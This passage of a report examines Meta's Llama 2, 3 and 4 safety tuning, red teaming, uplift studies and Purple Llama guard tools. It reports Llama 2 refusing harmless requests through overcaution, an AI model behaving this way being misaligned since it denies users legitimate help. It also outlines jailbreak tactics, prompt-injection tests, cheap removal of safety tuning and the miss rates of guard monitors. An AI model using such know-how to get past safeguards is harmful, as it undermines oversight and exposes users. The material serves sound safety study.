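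Companies can place responsible AI staff in product teams and still keep a central group. Kompella recommends involving ethics staff during development while keeping a separate group to oversee risk, law and compliance. Schroepfer had told Hao something similar: product teams take on more of the work as a field matures, but the company still needs a central team to keep up with new research. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reported that in March 2023 Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team, which had worked to build the company's AI principles into its products. Microsoft kept a central Office of Responsible AI to write the rules. Meta did nearly the opposite, moving its central specialists into product and infrastructure groups. It did keep a company-wide review of new products, but those reviewers had many concerns besides AI.

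TechTarget's other interviewees suggested less principled reasons for the split. Michael Bennett of Northeastern University thought Responsible AI might not have contributed enough to revenue, or that Meta might have expected new laws to make legal compliance more urgent than advice from its own ethicists. These are outsiders' guesses, and Meta didn't respond to TechTarget.

The team probably lost little formal power in the split, because it had little to begin with. Its members may even have gained influence over Llama, since they now worked beside the people training it. But they no longer had a manager who wasn't responsible for launching the model, which had made it easier to raise objections. The split may have done more harm to the work on Meta's other algorithms. The team had also worked on feeds, face detection and speech recognition, and most of its people now belonged to a group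 that built generative AI. Carvill promised continued support across the company but didn't specify who would maintain Fairness Flow, or whether the teams running the news feed and advertising would have to use it.

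## Who tuned Llama 2, 3 and 4 for safety, and how?

The teams that trained Llama 2 and Llama 3 also tuned them for safety, as part of turning the raw models into assistants. Responsible AI staff helped from Llama 2 onward, at first while their team was still in another part of Meta. Meta published long papers about both generations, but for Llama 4 it wrote a launch post with only a few paragraphs on safety and named nobody who worked on it.

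### The people behind Llama 2

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) lists the affiliation "GenAI, Meta" and thanks GenAI's executives, Ahmad Al-Dahle and Manohar Paluri, for their leadership. It also thanks four members of the original Llama team, including Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, for helping to start the work. It mentions Joelle Pineau, who led FAIR, only as an early reader of the paper. These credits fit the account that people from FAIR began Llama 2 and GenAI finished it.

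The contributors to the Llama 2 paper include Cristian Canton Ferrer, the head of Responsible AI, and Isabel Kloumann, a member of that team's predecessor. Responsible AI was still outside GenAI when the paper came out in July 2023. Canton is also one of 21 people thanked in the paper for organising the internal red team.

The acknowledgements name 14 "legal, policy, comms, marketing, and privacy partners" who helped guide the release. This suggests that they gave advice, though some may also have had to approve parts of the release. Privacy and legal staff had a clearer role earlier, when each training dataset went through Meta's standard privacy and legal review.

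### Safe answers first, then comparisons

Meta deliberately left toxic text in Llama 2's pre-training data. An automatic classifier rated about 0.2% of the documents as probably toxic. Touvron and colleagues argue that including such text makes the model more useful for detecting hate speech, and that heavy filtering can accidentally remove text about some groups of people. They also found that models trained on less filtered data needed fewer examples in safety tuning. On ToxiGen, a test for hateful text about different groups, 24.6% of the largest base model's outputs were toxic, compared with 0.01% for the safety-tuned chat version.

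Safety tuning began with examples from annotators, who thought up requests that might draw out a harmful answer, then wrote the answer the model should give instead. Meta gave them a list of risky topics, such as terrorism, self-harm and unqualified medical advice, and a list of tricks, such as false premises, misspellings and role play. A good answer dealt with any immediate danger, explained the risks and then offered more information if possible. Meta combined these examples with the ordinary ones in a single fine-tuning set of about 27,500.

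Meta stopped collecting safety examples after a few thousand, because the model was already writing safe answers that were often more detailed than the annotators' own. It then moved on to reinforcement learning from human feedback. For safety, annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour, picked the safer of two model answers, and labelled the answers as safe or unsafe. In 35% of the safety comparisons, both answers were unsafe. Meta discarded cases where an annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one.

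Over 14 weekly batches, Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons on helpfulness and safety together. It used them to train reward models. The basic penalty during this training is

loss = −log σ(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer),

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the loss is about 0.20. If the scores are the other way round, the loss is about 1.70, and the training program makes a larger correction.

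Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety because the two aims can conflict, as when a user asks for detailed instructions for making a bomb. Touvron and colleagues thought a single model might have trouble learning both which answer is better and which requests are dangerous. They also added a penalty to the safety model's training for misjudging whether an answer was safe. In one test, this raised the share of unsafe answers it caught from 73% to 90%.

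### How Meta combined the two scores

The assistant can learn from only one reward at a time, so Meta needed a rule for choosing between the scores. Let S be the safety score and H the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. Meta had also flagged the prompts in its data that might elicit unsafe answers. The rule was:

- if the prompt is flagged, or S is below 0.15, the reward is S;
- otherwise, the reward is H.

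The table applies the rule to four answers with invented scores.

| Prompt | Answer | S | H | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I unblock a drain? (not flagged) | Use a plunger | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| How do I unblock a drain? (not flagged) | Mix two cleaners that give off poisonous gas | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| How do I pick a lock? (flagged) | Full instructions | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| How do I pick a lock? (flagged) | Call a locksmith, with a note on the law | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.85 |

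The program then converts the reward to a scale without upper or lower limits, using the formula log(reward / (1 − reward)). The plunger answer's 0.75 becomes about 1.10, and the poisonous answer's 0.08 becomes about −2.44. Next, it rescales the scores to a standard average and spread. If the average was 0 and the spread 2, the plunger answer's score would become 0.55. Finally, it subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the penalty was 0.005 times the measured drift, so a drift of 20 would reduce the plunger answer's final reward to 0.45.

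On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all the unsafe answers. The flags on prompts therefore mattered a great deal. If nobody had flagged the lock question, the full instructions would have scored 0.90 and the locksmith answer only 0.40.

The rule also ignored the helpfulness score once a prompt was flagged, so a useless refusal could score as high as a careful, informative answer. Meta partly compensated by mixing 10% helpfulness data into the safety model's training, which made it better at choosing between two safe answers. But the rule may still have contributed to Llama 2's excessive caution.

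### Context distillation and the red team

Meta's third method was context distillation. The team put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a risky prompt, recorded the model's answer, and then trained the model to give the same answer to the prompt without the instruction. For some topics, they used a more specific instruction that explained how to answer that kind of request.

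This sometimes made good answers worse, because the model became vague and fell back on generic concerns. It also caused more refusals on harmless prompts. Meta therefore used the method only on adversarial prompts and kept the new answer only when the safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

More than 350 people took part in red teaming, including employees, contractors and staff from outside vendors. Some were specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, law, civil rights or responsible AI. They found, for example, that early models would refuse a harmful request and then carry it out, or would comply if someone asked for the answer as a song or a poem. Meta used these conversations as training data and tested each new version. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average number of successful attacks per person per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45. New versions also resisted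 about 90% of the prompts that had worked in earlier exercises.

The red team also tested whether the models could help someone make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Touvron and colleagues call the findings "marginal" and write that Meta mitigated them, but give no further details. All the red team's tests targeted answers in English.

Meta trained a 34-billion-parameter version and reported its results, but delayed its release because there had not been enough time to red-team it. The paper doesn't identify who made that decision. Meta released the other three sizes on schedule.

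### Did Llama 2 refuse too much?

Meta conceded in the paper that its safety tuning sometimes went too far. To study this, the team kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and increased the safety examples in steps from none to about 100,000. The model became much safer, and its average helpfulness score didn't fall, but it more often refused legitimate requests over irrelevant safety concerns.

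False refusals remained rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%. The rate was much higher on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had written to look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. With more safety data, the model also responded more cautiously to a request about a dessert called "sex in a pan".

*XSTest* (2023), which tested models with safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, found the same fault in several leading models and attributed it to oversensitivity to particular words. One version of Llama 2 readily explained how to blow up a balloon or hammer in a tack, while another called such questions "not meaningful" and didn't answer. System prompts, the instructions a developer puts before a conversation, could change this behaviour but didn't reliably fix it.

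Oversensitivity to words is probably only part of the explanation, because Meta's examples also taught caution directly. In one sample, a user asks for a brutal roast with swearing, and the annotator wrote a refusal that recommends constructive feedback. In another, Llama 2 refuses to write a "silly guide" claiming that the moon landing was faked, which the paper presents as an example of context distillation. Many people would consider both requests harmless, but Llama 2's trainers wanted it to refuse requests like these.

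### How Llama 3 balanced two kinds of error

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, published in July 2024, was the first Llama paper after the Responsible AI team's split. Its byline is "Llama Team, AI @ Meta", which doesn't name GenAI, and it lists hundreds of people. Core contributors had worked on Llama 3 for at least two thirds of the project, and ordinary contributors for at least a fifth. Canton, Kloumann and four others who had helped to organise the Llama 2 red team were now core contributors, as was Al-Dahle. Rachad Alao, the engineering head of Generative AI Trust and Safety, was an ordinary contributor.

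The list of Llama 3 contributors doesn't give people's departments, but it includes ten of the 14 legal, policy, communications, marketing and privacy staff whom Meta had thanked for Llama 2. Jon Carvill, the spokesman who had explained the Responsible AI split, is on the list. These staff had apparently become more closely involved in the project, but a credit doesn't show whether they could object to a release.

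Safety work started earlier in training for Llama 3 than for Llama 2. Meta filtered out websites that its safety standards ranked as harmful, which it had chosen not to do for Llama 2. In post-training, it again mixed safety examples with ordinary ones during fine-tuning. It replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation, a simpler method that adjusts the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, and included safety pairs at that stage too. Safety tuning was still part of the main process, with its own data and tests.

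The team tried to reduce two error rates at once. The violation rate is the share of adversarial prompts that the model answers in a way that breaks Meta's safety policy. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that it refuses. Neither rate means much alone, because a model that refuses every prompt has a violation rate of zero but a false refusal rate of 100%.

To train and test for both, Meta collected adversarial prompts and borderline ones. An adversarial prompt might ask how to hack voting machines to help a candidate win. A borderline prompt resembles a harmful one but has a safe and useful answer, such as a question about how to steal the spotlight from a friend who always acts like the main character. Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse adversarial prompts and answer borderline ones. It used more borderline examples in the most difficult risk areas, where a model trained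 only on refusals would presumably have refused almost everything.

The 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter model to become about as safe. Larger models were also better at telling the two sorts of prompt apart. The team wrote a guideline for the tone of refusals and rewrote older examples to match it.

Safety learned in English didn't carry over reliably to other languages, so Meta collected separate data for each one. Its red team, whose size the paper doesn't give, found that mixing languages in one conversation could easily produce harmful answers. Long conversations were also risky because an attacker could start with a harmless request and escalate gradually. Sometimes adding the word "hypothetically" was enough to get a harmful answer.

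In Meta's tests, the 405-billion-parameter model broke the rules much less often than a competing open model, but it also refused more harmless prompts. Adding the guard model Llama Guard 3 cut its violations in English by 86% and roughly doubled its false refusals. Meta had more than 4,000 test prompts for each language or ability, but kept them private and didn't name the competitors. It acknowledged that outsiders couldn't reproduce the results.

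Meta took more care to keep its tests of the model's general quality independent. A separate team prepared the pre-training data and had strong incentives to keep test questions out of it. Only a small group of researchers who weren't developing the model could see or run the human evaluations. The paper describes no similar separation for the safety tests, whose results helped the team improve the model. Using the results this way is a sensible way to find faults, but it makes the final scores less independent.

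### Could Llama 3 help an attacker?

Meta ran two uplift studies, which compared people using Llama 3 with people who had only the internet. The cyberattack study had 62 internal volunteers, 31 experts in offensive security and 31 novices. They first tried a simulated hacking challenge with internet access but no language model, then a different challenge of similar difficulty with both the internet and Llama 3 405B. Meta compared how many phases of the attack they completed in each challenge and found no significant uplift for either group.

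Everyone did the unaided challenge first, so practice might have made Llama 3 look more helpful than it was, yet Llama 3 still made no significant difference. But tiredness or a slightly harder second challenge could have hidden a real benefit, and with only 31 people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest one. The paper doesn't give the completion rates, so readers can't judge how large an effect is consistent with the results.

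Meta also tested whether the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter models could carry out a ransomware attack by themselves. Both were good at finding open ports and services on the target computer, but neither broke in. The smaller model made 20 attempts and the larger made 23.

The chemical and biological study had a stronger design. Teams of two spent six hours writing a fictitious attack plan that covered acquiring, producing, weaponising and delivering the agent. Some teams had no formal training and others had some scientific or operational experience. The control teams had only the internet, while the others also had Llama 3, which could search the web, run code and draw on hundreds of relevant scientific papers that Meta had loaded.

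Experts in biology, chemistry and operational planning then scored each plan for scientific accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and likelihood of success. They used a Delphi process, a structured way for experts to revise their judgements, to reduce bias and disagreement. Meta combined the scores for each stage into one overall score. It found no significant improvement from Llama 3, either across all the teams or when it separated them by model or type of weapon. It concluded that releasing Llama 3 carried a low risk of increasing the danger from such weapons.

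This was far more evidence than Meta had published about the first LLaMA. The control group makes the comparison meaningful, and Meta ran a preliminary study to check that it would have enough participants to detect an effect. But the paper doesn't report how many teams took part or how large the differences were. A six-hour planning exercise also can't show how much a model would help someone over months of laboratory work, when they could ask it about each failed step.

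### What Meta disclosed about Llama 4

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025, and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth. Meta's *Llama 4* page still presents them as the latest Llama generation. The company doesn't seem to have published a technical paper on Llama 4. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), which has almost the same title as the launch post, is a set of notes based on Meta's announcement and other public information.

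Meta's launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), describes a change in post-training. Meta used lighter fine-tuning, then a large stage of reinforcement learning, then light preference training, because too much fine-tuning had limited what the model could learn later. For Maverick, it dropped more than half of the fine-tuning data as too easy. On safety tuning, the post mentions only "the right level of safety data at each stage", which suggests that safety was still part of the main process. The post doesn't specify how much safety data Meta used or how it set the balance.

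According to the post, Meta also built an automated attacker called GOAT (Generative Offensive Agent Testing), which imitates a moderately skilled person trying to get past the model's safeguards over several messages. GOAT covered the known risks so that human experts could look for new ones.

In parts of Llama 4's model card reproduced by ConductAtlas, a website that records companies' terms and policies, Meta says in general terms that it worked with subject experts and paid special attention to weapons, child safety and cyberattacks. It also warns that Llama 4 isn't designed to be deployed in isolation and needs additional guardrails, and it tells developers to do their own safety testing and tuning before they deploy an application.

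Meta had given similar advice for earlier generations, along with a good deal of evidence. The Llama 4 launch post contains no violation rates, general false refusal rate or uplift results, and it omits the size of the red team and the names of contributors. Meta may well have done all this work, but outsiders can't tell whether Llama 4's testers used the same methods as Llama 3's, or whether the results were better or worse.

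The training data is also less certain. Touvron and colleagues wrote that Llama 2 used no data from Meta's users. According to Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* catalogue page, Llama 4's data included public Instagram and Facebook posts and people's interactions with Meta AI. In its *Meta Transparency Report*, Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades AI developers on disclosure, gave Meta a score of zero for identifying its five largest public data sources.

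The most precise figures on Llama 4's behaviour are about politics. Meta wrote that leading language models had historically leaned left on debated topics, which it blamed on the text on the internet. It wanted Llama to explain both sides of an argument and refuse less often. On debated political and social topics, refusals fell from 7% in Llama 3.3 to below 2% in Llama 4. Unequal refusals, which presumably means answering one side's question but refusing the other's, fell below 1% on one set of questions. Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3, and about as often as Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI.

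This continued the move away from Llama 2's caution. Meta had mainly tried to stop Llama 3 from mistaking harmless requests for dangerous ones, but it also wanted Llama 4 to discuss subjects that some users would find objectionable. Refusing fewer political questions doesn't make a model more willing to help with a weapon, so these figures aren't evidence that Meta weakened its other safeguards. But they are the only refusal rates in the launch post, and Meta didn't publish the questions behind them, so outsiders can't easily check whether its idea of political balance is fair.

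### How easily can someone remove safety tuning?

Further training can cheaply undo an open model's safety tuning. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) removed the safety tuning from all three sizes of Llama 2's chat model, using one graphics chip and less than $200. The altered 70-billion-parameter model refused about 1% of harmful requests on two tests, and did about as well as before on two tests of general ability. Jeffrey Ladish was the security researcher who had predicted a wave of spam after the first LLaMA leaked.

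Llama 3's safety tuning was no harder to remove. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing it from the 8-billion-parameter model in one minute and from the 70-billion-parameter model in half an hour, again on a single chip. Slower, standard methods cost less than $2.50 even for the larger model. Anyone who has done this can then share a small file that removes the safeguards from other people's copies.

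Developers can also weaken a model's safety by accident when they train it for a new task. *Safe LoRA* (2024) proposes a way to prevent this. In one experiment on Llama 2, ordinary further training raised the model's score on summarising conversations from 34% to about 50%, while training with Safe LoRA raised it to 49%. The method also kept the model safe when the new training data was harmful. It would be useful to a bank or school that wants to adapt Llama, but an attacker can choose not to use it.

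Meta also released the base versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 without safety tuning, so some attackers would have no safety tuning to remove. It warned developers to add safety tuning before deploying the Llama 2 base models. The base models are less convenient than the chat versions, but a competent programmer can train them to follow instructions.

Safety tuning still matters for open models because most people use them unmodified and most developers don't want to remove it, but it can't do much to stop a determined attacker. Lermen and colleagues therefore argued in October 2023 that anyone assessing the risk of releasing weights should test what further training could do. "The Llama 3 Herd of Models", published nine months later, describes Meta's two uplift studies but doesn't mention a version of the model without safety tuning. If the participants used the standard model, it may have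 refused some of their questions, and an attacker could have removed those refusals for a few dollars. In that case, Meta's finding of no significant uplift applied to a safer model than the one an attacker would have used.

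## What was Purple Llama, and could it stop a release?

Purple Llama, which Meta launched in December 2023, gave developers free tools for adding their own safeguards to a model and tests for finding its security faults. Developers may need their own safeguards because safety tuning is easy to remove from a model with open weights, and even intact it can't suit every use. For example, a pharmacy's chatbot should discuss drugs that a children's homework helper probably shouldn't. The project had no power to stop Meta from releasing a model, although Meta later named one of the project's tests as evidence it might consider before a release.

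Meta published *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) on 7 December, about three weeks after news broke that it was splitting up its Responsible AI team. The name comes from cybersecurity, where red teams attack a system, blue teams defend it, and purple teams do both. People had downloaded Llama models more than 100 million times by then, and Meta wanted to "level the playing field" for those building on them. It promised licences allowing commercial use and listed Microsoft, Google Cloud and Nvidia among its partners. Meta's *Introducing Purple Llama for Safe and Responsible AI Development* (2023) linked the project to risks covered by companies' AI commitments to the White House.

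The first release had two main parts, a guard model called Llama Guard and a set of security tests called CyberSecEval. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, thought it had missed an important problem, prompt injection. In this attack, someone puts instructions into text that the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them instead of the developer's. Willison (2023), in *8th December 2023*, complained that Meta's material mentioned prompt injection only once and described it incorrectly. Meta added tests for it four months later.

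### How Llama Guard judges a conversation

Llama Guard is itself a language model. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, took the smallest version of Llama 2 and trained it to decide whether a message breaks a set of rules. It works like this:

1. The developer's program gives Llama Guard a numbered list of hazards, with a description of what is and isn't acceptable under each. Meta's original list had six: violence and hate, sexual content, criminal planning, illegal weapons, controlled drugs, and self-harm.
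2. The program adds the conversation and specifies whether to judge the user's messages or the assistant's replies.
3. Llama Guard writes "safe" or "unsafe". If the answer is "unsafe", it adds the codes of the hazards involved.
4. The program acts on the answer, for example by blocking the reply.

In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. When the program has Llama Guard check the user's message, the answer should be "safe", because the question is innocent. For the assistant's reply, it should be "unsafe", with the code for criminal planning. According to Inan and colleagues, earlier moderation tools didn't separate checking users' messages from checking assistants' replies.

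Developers can also make the filter stricter or looser. Llama Guard calculates the probability that its first word will be "unsafe", and an app can use this probability as a score. A children's app might block every reply that scores above 0.3, while an app for crime novelists might block only those above 0.8.

Developers can also change the list of hazards. If a developer deletes criminal planning, Llama Guard should accept the zoo reply. The researchers trained it to do this by taking some unsafe training examples, removing the relevant hazards from the instructions and changing the correct answer to "safe".

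The training data was fairly small. The team took opening messages from a public Anthropic dataset, had an internal Llama model write a mix of helpful answers and refusals, and asked Meta's in-house red team to label the results. This produced 13,997 pairs of messages and replies. Three quarters were used for training and the rest for testing.

The table gives the main results. The measure combines precision, the share of flagged messages that are unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe messages that the tool flags, across all possible thresholds. A perfect tool scores 1, and random guessing would score about 0.48 on Meta's user messages, since roughly 48% of them were unsafe.

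| Test | Llama Guard | OpenAI's moderation tool | Perspective, a comment filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's test, user messages | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's test, assistant replies | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's moderation test | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat, real chatbot conversations | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard's large lead on Meta's test isn't very informative, because the test came from the same pool as its training data and followed Meta's rules, while the other two tools were trained on different rules. On the outside tests, which are a better guide, Llama Guard was about as good as OpenAI's tool, and it moved ahead on OpenAI's own test (0.872) when the instructions included a few examples of each hazard. That was a good result for a free model that developers could adapt.

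Llama Guard was less reliable in some areas than the averages suggest. The dataset had only 89 user messages about suicide and self-harm, which would leave about 22 for the test. All the safety training was in English. Inan and colleagues also warned that prompt injection might alter Llama Guard's judgement or bypass it.

### What CyberSecEval measures

CyberSecEval measures how a model behaves when it writes code or is asked to help with a cyberattack. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) describes the first edition, which had two kinds of test.

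One test measures how often a model writes insecure code for someone who wants ordinary software. The team built a scanner that looks for 189 risky patterns and ran it over open-source programs. When it found one, such as a C command that copies text without checking whether it will fit, the team gave the model being tested the ten preceding lines and asked it to continue. They also had a language model turn some of these passages into requests for similar code. The scanner then checked the tested model's code for known faults.

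Seven models from Meta and OpenAI wrote insecure code in 30% of cases on average. The models that were better at coding tended to write insecure code more often. Bhatt and colleagues suspect that models which learn more from human code also learn more of its insecure practices.

The other test consists of 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks, covering ten categories of attack technique. Other language models judge whether each answer would be useful to an attacker. On average, the models being tested complied with 53% of the requests. When people checked a sample of 465 answers, 94% of those the judges marked as harmful were harmful, but the judges missed 16% of the harmful answers. If those error rates held for the whole test, the true compliance rate would be closer to 59%.

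But helping wasn't always wrong. Some requests were written as if from a researcher or security tester, and security staff do need to scan networks and write test attacks. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) acknowledged this problem in *CyberSecEval 2* and added harmless requests that look suspicious, so that developers could also measure false refusals.

The second edition also introduced prompt injection tests. In a typical case, the developer's instructions tell the model to keep a password secret, a later message is designed to make it reveal the password, and a judge model checks whether it did. Each model failed between 26% and 41% of these tests. Another new test measured how often models complied with requests to attack the computer on which they were running code. The rates ranged from 13% to 47%.

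### What the third edition adds about Llama 3

The third edition appeared on 23 July 2024, together with the largest Llama 3 model. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports tests that Meta ran "to support the development of" Llama 3 and gives a fuller account of Meta's cyberattack uplift study.

Novices completed 22% more phases of the attack with Llama 3 than without it, and took about nine minutes less per phase. Experts completed 6% fewer phases with it. Neither difference was statistically significant, because results varied widely between participants, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the study could detect only large effects.

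Two other details make the study more convincing than it seemed in the main Llama 3 paper. Meta randomly varied which of the two challenges people attempted first, so a harder second challenge is unlikely to have hidden a benefit. Participants also used an "unmoderated" model, which may mean it had no safety tuning or only that no guard model was checking it. Either way, refusals were probably less of an obstacle than in Meta's ordinary chatbot.

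Meta ran a new phishing test on a version of Llama 3 without the tuning that makes it refuse harmful requests. The model tried to persuade simulated victims, played by another language model, to take actions such as opening a malicious attachment. Human graders gave the largest Llama 3 an average of 2.62 out of 5 for persuasiveness, compared with 2.90 for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Simulated victims may be easier or harder to fool than real ones, so the comparison between models is more useful than the scores.

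### From one guard model to a set of filters

Meta added more tools as it released new models. Llama Guard 2, released in April 2024, used a broader list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks. Llama Guard 3 followed in July. It was built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and also covered attacks on the computer that runs a model's code.

Llama Guard 3 was less effective against requests for cyberattacks than it was in general. It cut Llama 3's violations in English by 86% overall, but by only about half on CyberSecEval's attack requests. When it checked both messages and replies, it also blocked 10% of the harmless but suspicious-looking requests. Checking only the replies reduced this to 2%.

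Code Shield, another tool from April 2024, blocks insecure code before it reaches the user. A quick scan takes about 60 milliseconds, and a slower one examines anything suspicious. Code Shield uses the same scanner as CyberSecEval, so a good result on those tests is little evidence that it catches faults outside the scanner's rules. In a manual check, the scanner had found 79% of the insecure code.

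Prompt Guard, released in July 2024, detects prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are messages meant to get a model to ignore its safety training. Wan and colleagues report that it caught 97.5% of jailbreaks in a new set of real examples and wrongly flagged 3.9% of harmless messages. Because most messages are harmless, false alarms can still outnumber the jailbreaks caught. If an app received 10,000 messages, 100 of them jailbreaks, Prompt Guard would catch about 98 jailbreaks and wrongly flag about 386 harmless messages. Wan and colleagues therefore advised developers to train it further on their own app's traffic. It caught 71.4% of injections hidden in documents, which they considered the greater danger to users, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

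By 2025, developers were building agents, which can browse the web, send email or edit code on a user's behalf. An injected instruction can do much more damage when a model can take these actions. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) combined a new version of Prompt Guard with Code Shield and an experimental tool called AlignmentCheck, which uses a language model to check the agent's reasoning for signs that its goal has changed. For example, if a user asks an agent to book a flight and instructions on a web page lead it to start planning to forward the user's email, AlignmentCheck should detect that the plan is unrelated to the flight.

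According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, the new Prompt Guard caught 97.5% of attacks and flagged 1% of harmless messages. In another test, 3.3% of jailbreak attempts got past it, compared with 13.7% for the next-best tool. Chennabasappa and colleagues write that Meta uses LlamaFirewall in its own products.

Meta released LlamaFirewall on 29 April 2025. The Hacker News' *Meta Launches LlamaFirewall Framework* (2025) reports that Meta updated Llama Guard and CyberSecEval at the same time. Llama Guard 4 can check images as well as text, and CyberSecEval 4 includes a test of whether AI can repair security flaws.

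### Who built the tools, and does anyone still maintain them?

Purple Llama was a label for work by several departments and doesn't seem to have been a unit with its own staff. Llama Guard came from GenAI, and its paper thanks GenAI's head, Ahmad Al-Dahle, as an executive sponsor, as well as Cristian Canton Ferrer, the head of Responsible AI.

CyberSecEval was mainly the work of Meta's security engineers. Joshua Saxe was the contact for its first three editions and the last-named author of the LlamaFirewall paper. The 2023 paper thanks nine teams, including offensive security, product security, Responsible AI, GenAI and FAIR. The 2024 paper thanks almost the same teams, with AI Security in place of Secure Application Frameworks. It still includes Responsible AI, eight months after the split, though the writers may have copied the old list.

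This work continued for a while after Meta created its superintelligence division in June 2025. That September, Saxe and several colleagues published CyberSOCEval, which tests how well models analyse malware and threat reports. The AI Security Team and the superintelligence division's Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team are credited with Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026. An author list in Pulse Augur's *Meta releases Muse Spark LLM after safety and risk assessment* includes Ivan Evtimov, who worked on the first CyberSecEval, and Jean-Christophe Testud, who worked on LlamaFirewall, so at least some of the people who built Purple Llama's tools have gone on to test Meta's newest models.

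The tools have had less visible attention. The project's code moved from FAIR's section of GitHub, a site where developers share code, to the section for Llama. In June 2026 it was still open there, while Meta had archived its Llama 3 and Code Llama repositories, making them read-only. But an open repository isn't necessarily being updated. piwheels' *llamafirewall* lists 13 versions of LlamaFirewall, twelve from a single week in April 2025 and the last from 29 May 2025, with nothing newer a year later.

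Others have kept parts of the project in use. The UK AI Security Institute's *CyberSecEval 4* adapts the tests for the British government's public collection, but leaves out two prototypes that need more work. The tools were still available in mid-2026, but late in the year it is unclear whether Meta still maintains them, and LlamaFirewall looks dormant.

### Evidence for a release, without a veto

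Meta's launch announcements gave Purple Llama no authority over Meta's own models. Its tools were for developers, and Meta only recommended that developers filter a model's inputs and outputs. According to PyPI's *LlamaFirewall* page, developers themselves install the package, download the guard models and choose which scanner applies to which messages.

CyberSecEval came closest to influencing a release. Bhatt and colleagues intended it partly for companies still training a model, which could fix faults before publishing it. The Frontier AI Framework, Meta's February 2025 policy on catastrophic risk, cites CyberSecEval as a test Meta developed for cybersecurity risks (Meta, 2025). Meta's leaders would weigh the evidence and decide whether to release a model.

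Even this influence was weak. The framework set no fixed tests for every model, so CyberSecEval wasn't clearly required, and its makers couldn't delay a release simply by withholding results. There seems to be no public case of a poor CyberSecEval score delaying a Llama model. By 2026 Meta was relying more on other tests. The cybersecurity results in the summary of the Muse Spark report come from benchmarks such as Cybench and CyberGym.

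Purple Llama may have made releases easier. In July 2024 Wan and colleagues found that the largest Llama 3 model wrote insecure code in 31% of one set of tests, and that 22% of prompt injections succeeded against it. They recommended Code Shield for the insecure code and Prompt Guard for the injections, and Meta released the model the same day. Competing models had similar faults, so the release wasn't reckless. But Wan and colleagues explained that for risks to developers and their users, "we look at the performance with the guardrails in place". Meta was judging Llama as if developers would add safeguards, though it didn't require them to.

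### Who should be responsible for an application's safety?

Meta had good reasons to leave some of this work to developers. Only the developer knows whether a chatbot will serve children or chemists, and whether it can only answer questions or also send money. A small company couldn't easily build its own guard model, but it could adapt Meta's. Sahana Chennabasappa, the LlamaFirewall paper's lead author, told Help Net Security that the tool works with any AI system, open or closed, whose developers can add security mechanisms. So developers who use a competitor's model benefit too.

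Openness also helped researchers, because anyone can run CyberSecEval's automated tests on a new model or check the tests for mistakes. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of tests for malicious code, calls CyberSecEval the longest-running suite of cybersecurity benchmarks for language models.

The main objection is that Meta decided to release Llama but left much of the work of making it safe to developers with less money and expertise. Those developers also had reasons to skip it. Llama Guard 3 was as large as the smallest Llama 3, so a developer who had chosen that model to save money would have to run a second model of the same size. The guard would also block some legitimate customers. Meta doesn't seem to have published how many Llama applications use any of these tools, so it's hard to know how realistic it was to assume that developers would use them.

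Guards also do little about deliberate misuse of open weights, because an attacker can leave them out. For phishing and hacking, Wan and colleagues urged companies hosting Llama 3 to monitor its use and add Llama Guard. They expected real attackers to find ways around a guard, and considered monitoring and isolating the computer essential as well. The objection is strongest for deliberate misuse, because developers who build honest applications can't reduce that risk.

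Meta runs its own safeguards on its hosted models. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) also advises developers to add safeguards, restrict the tools an agent can use and isolate its workspace, but a developer who ignores this advice still has some protection from Meta's. A Llama developer who ignored similar advice had only the model's safety tuning.

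## Who approved a Llama release between 2023 and 2025?

Mark Zuckerberg decided to release Llama 2 with open weights, according to Yann LeCun, who took part in the debate. Meta doesn't seem to have disclosed who approved Llama 3 or Llama 4. From February 2025, a written policy gave the decision on Meta's most advanced models to "a leadership team", but Meta didn't disclose the members' names or job titles.

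### The weekly calls about Llama 2

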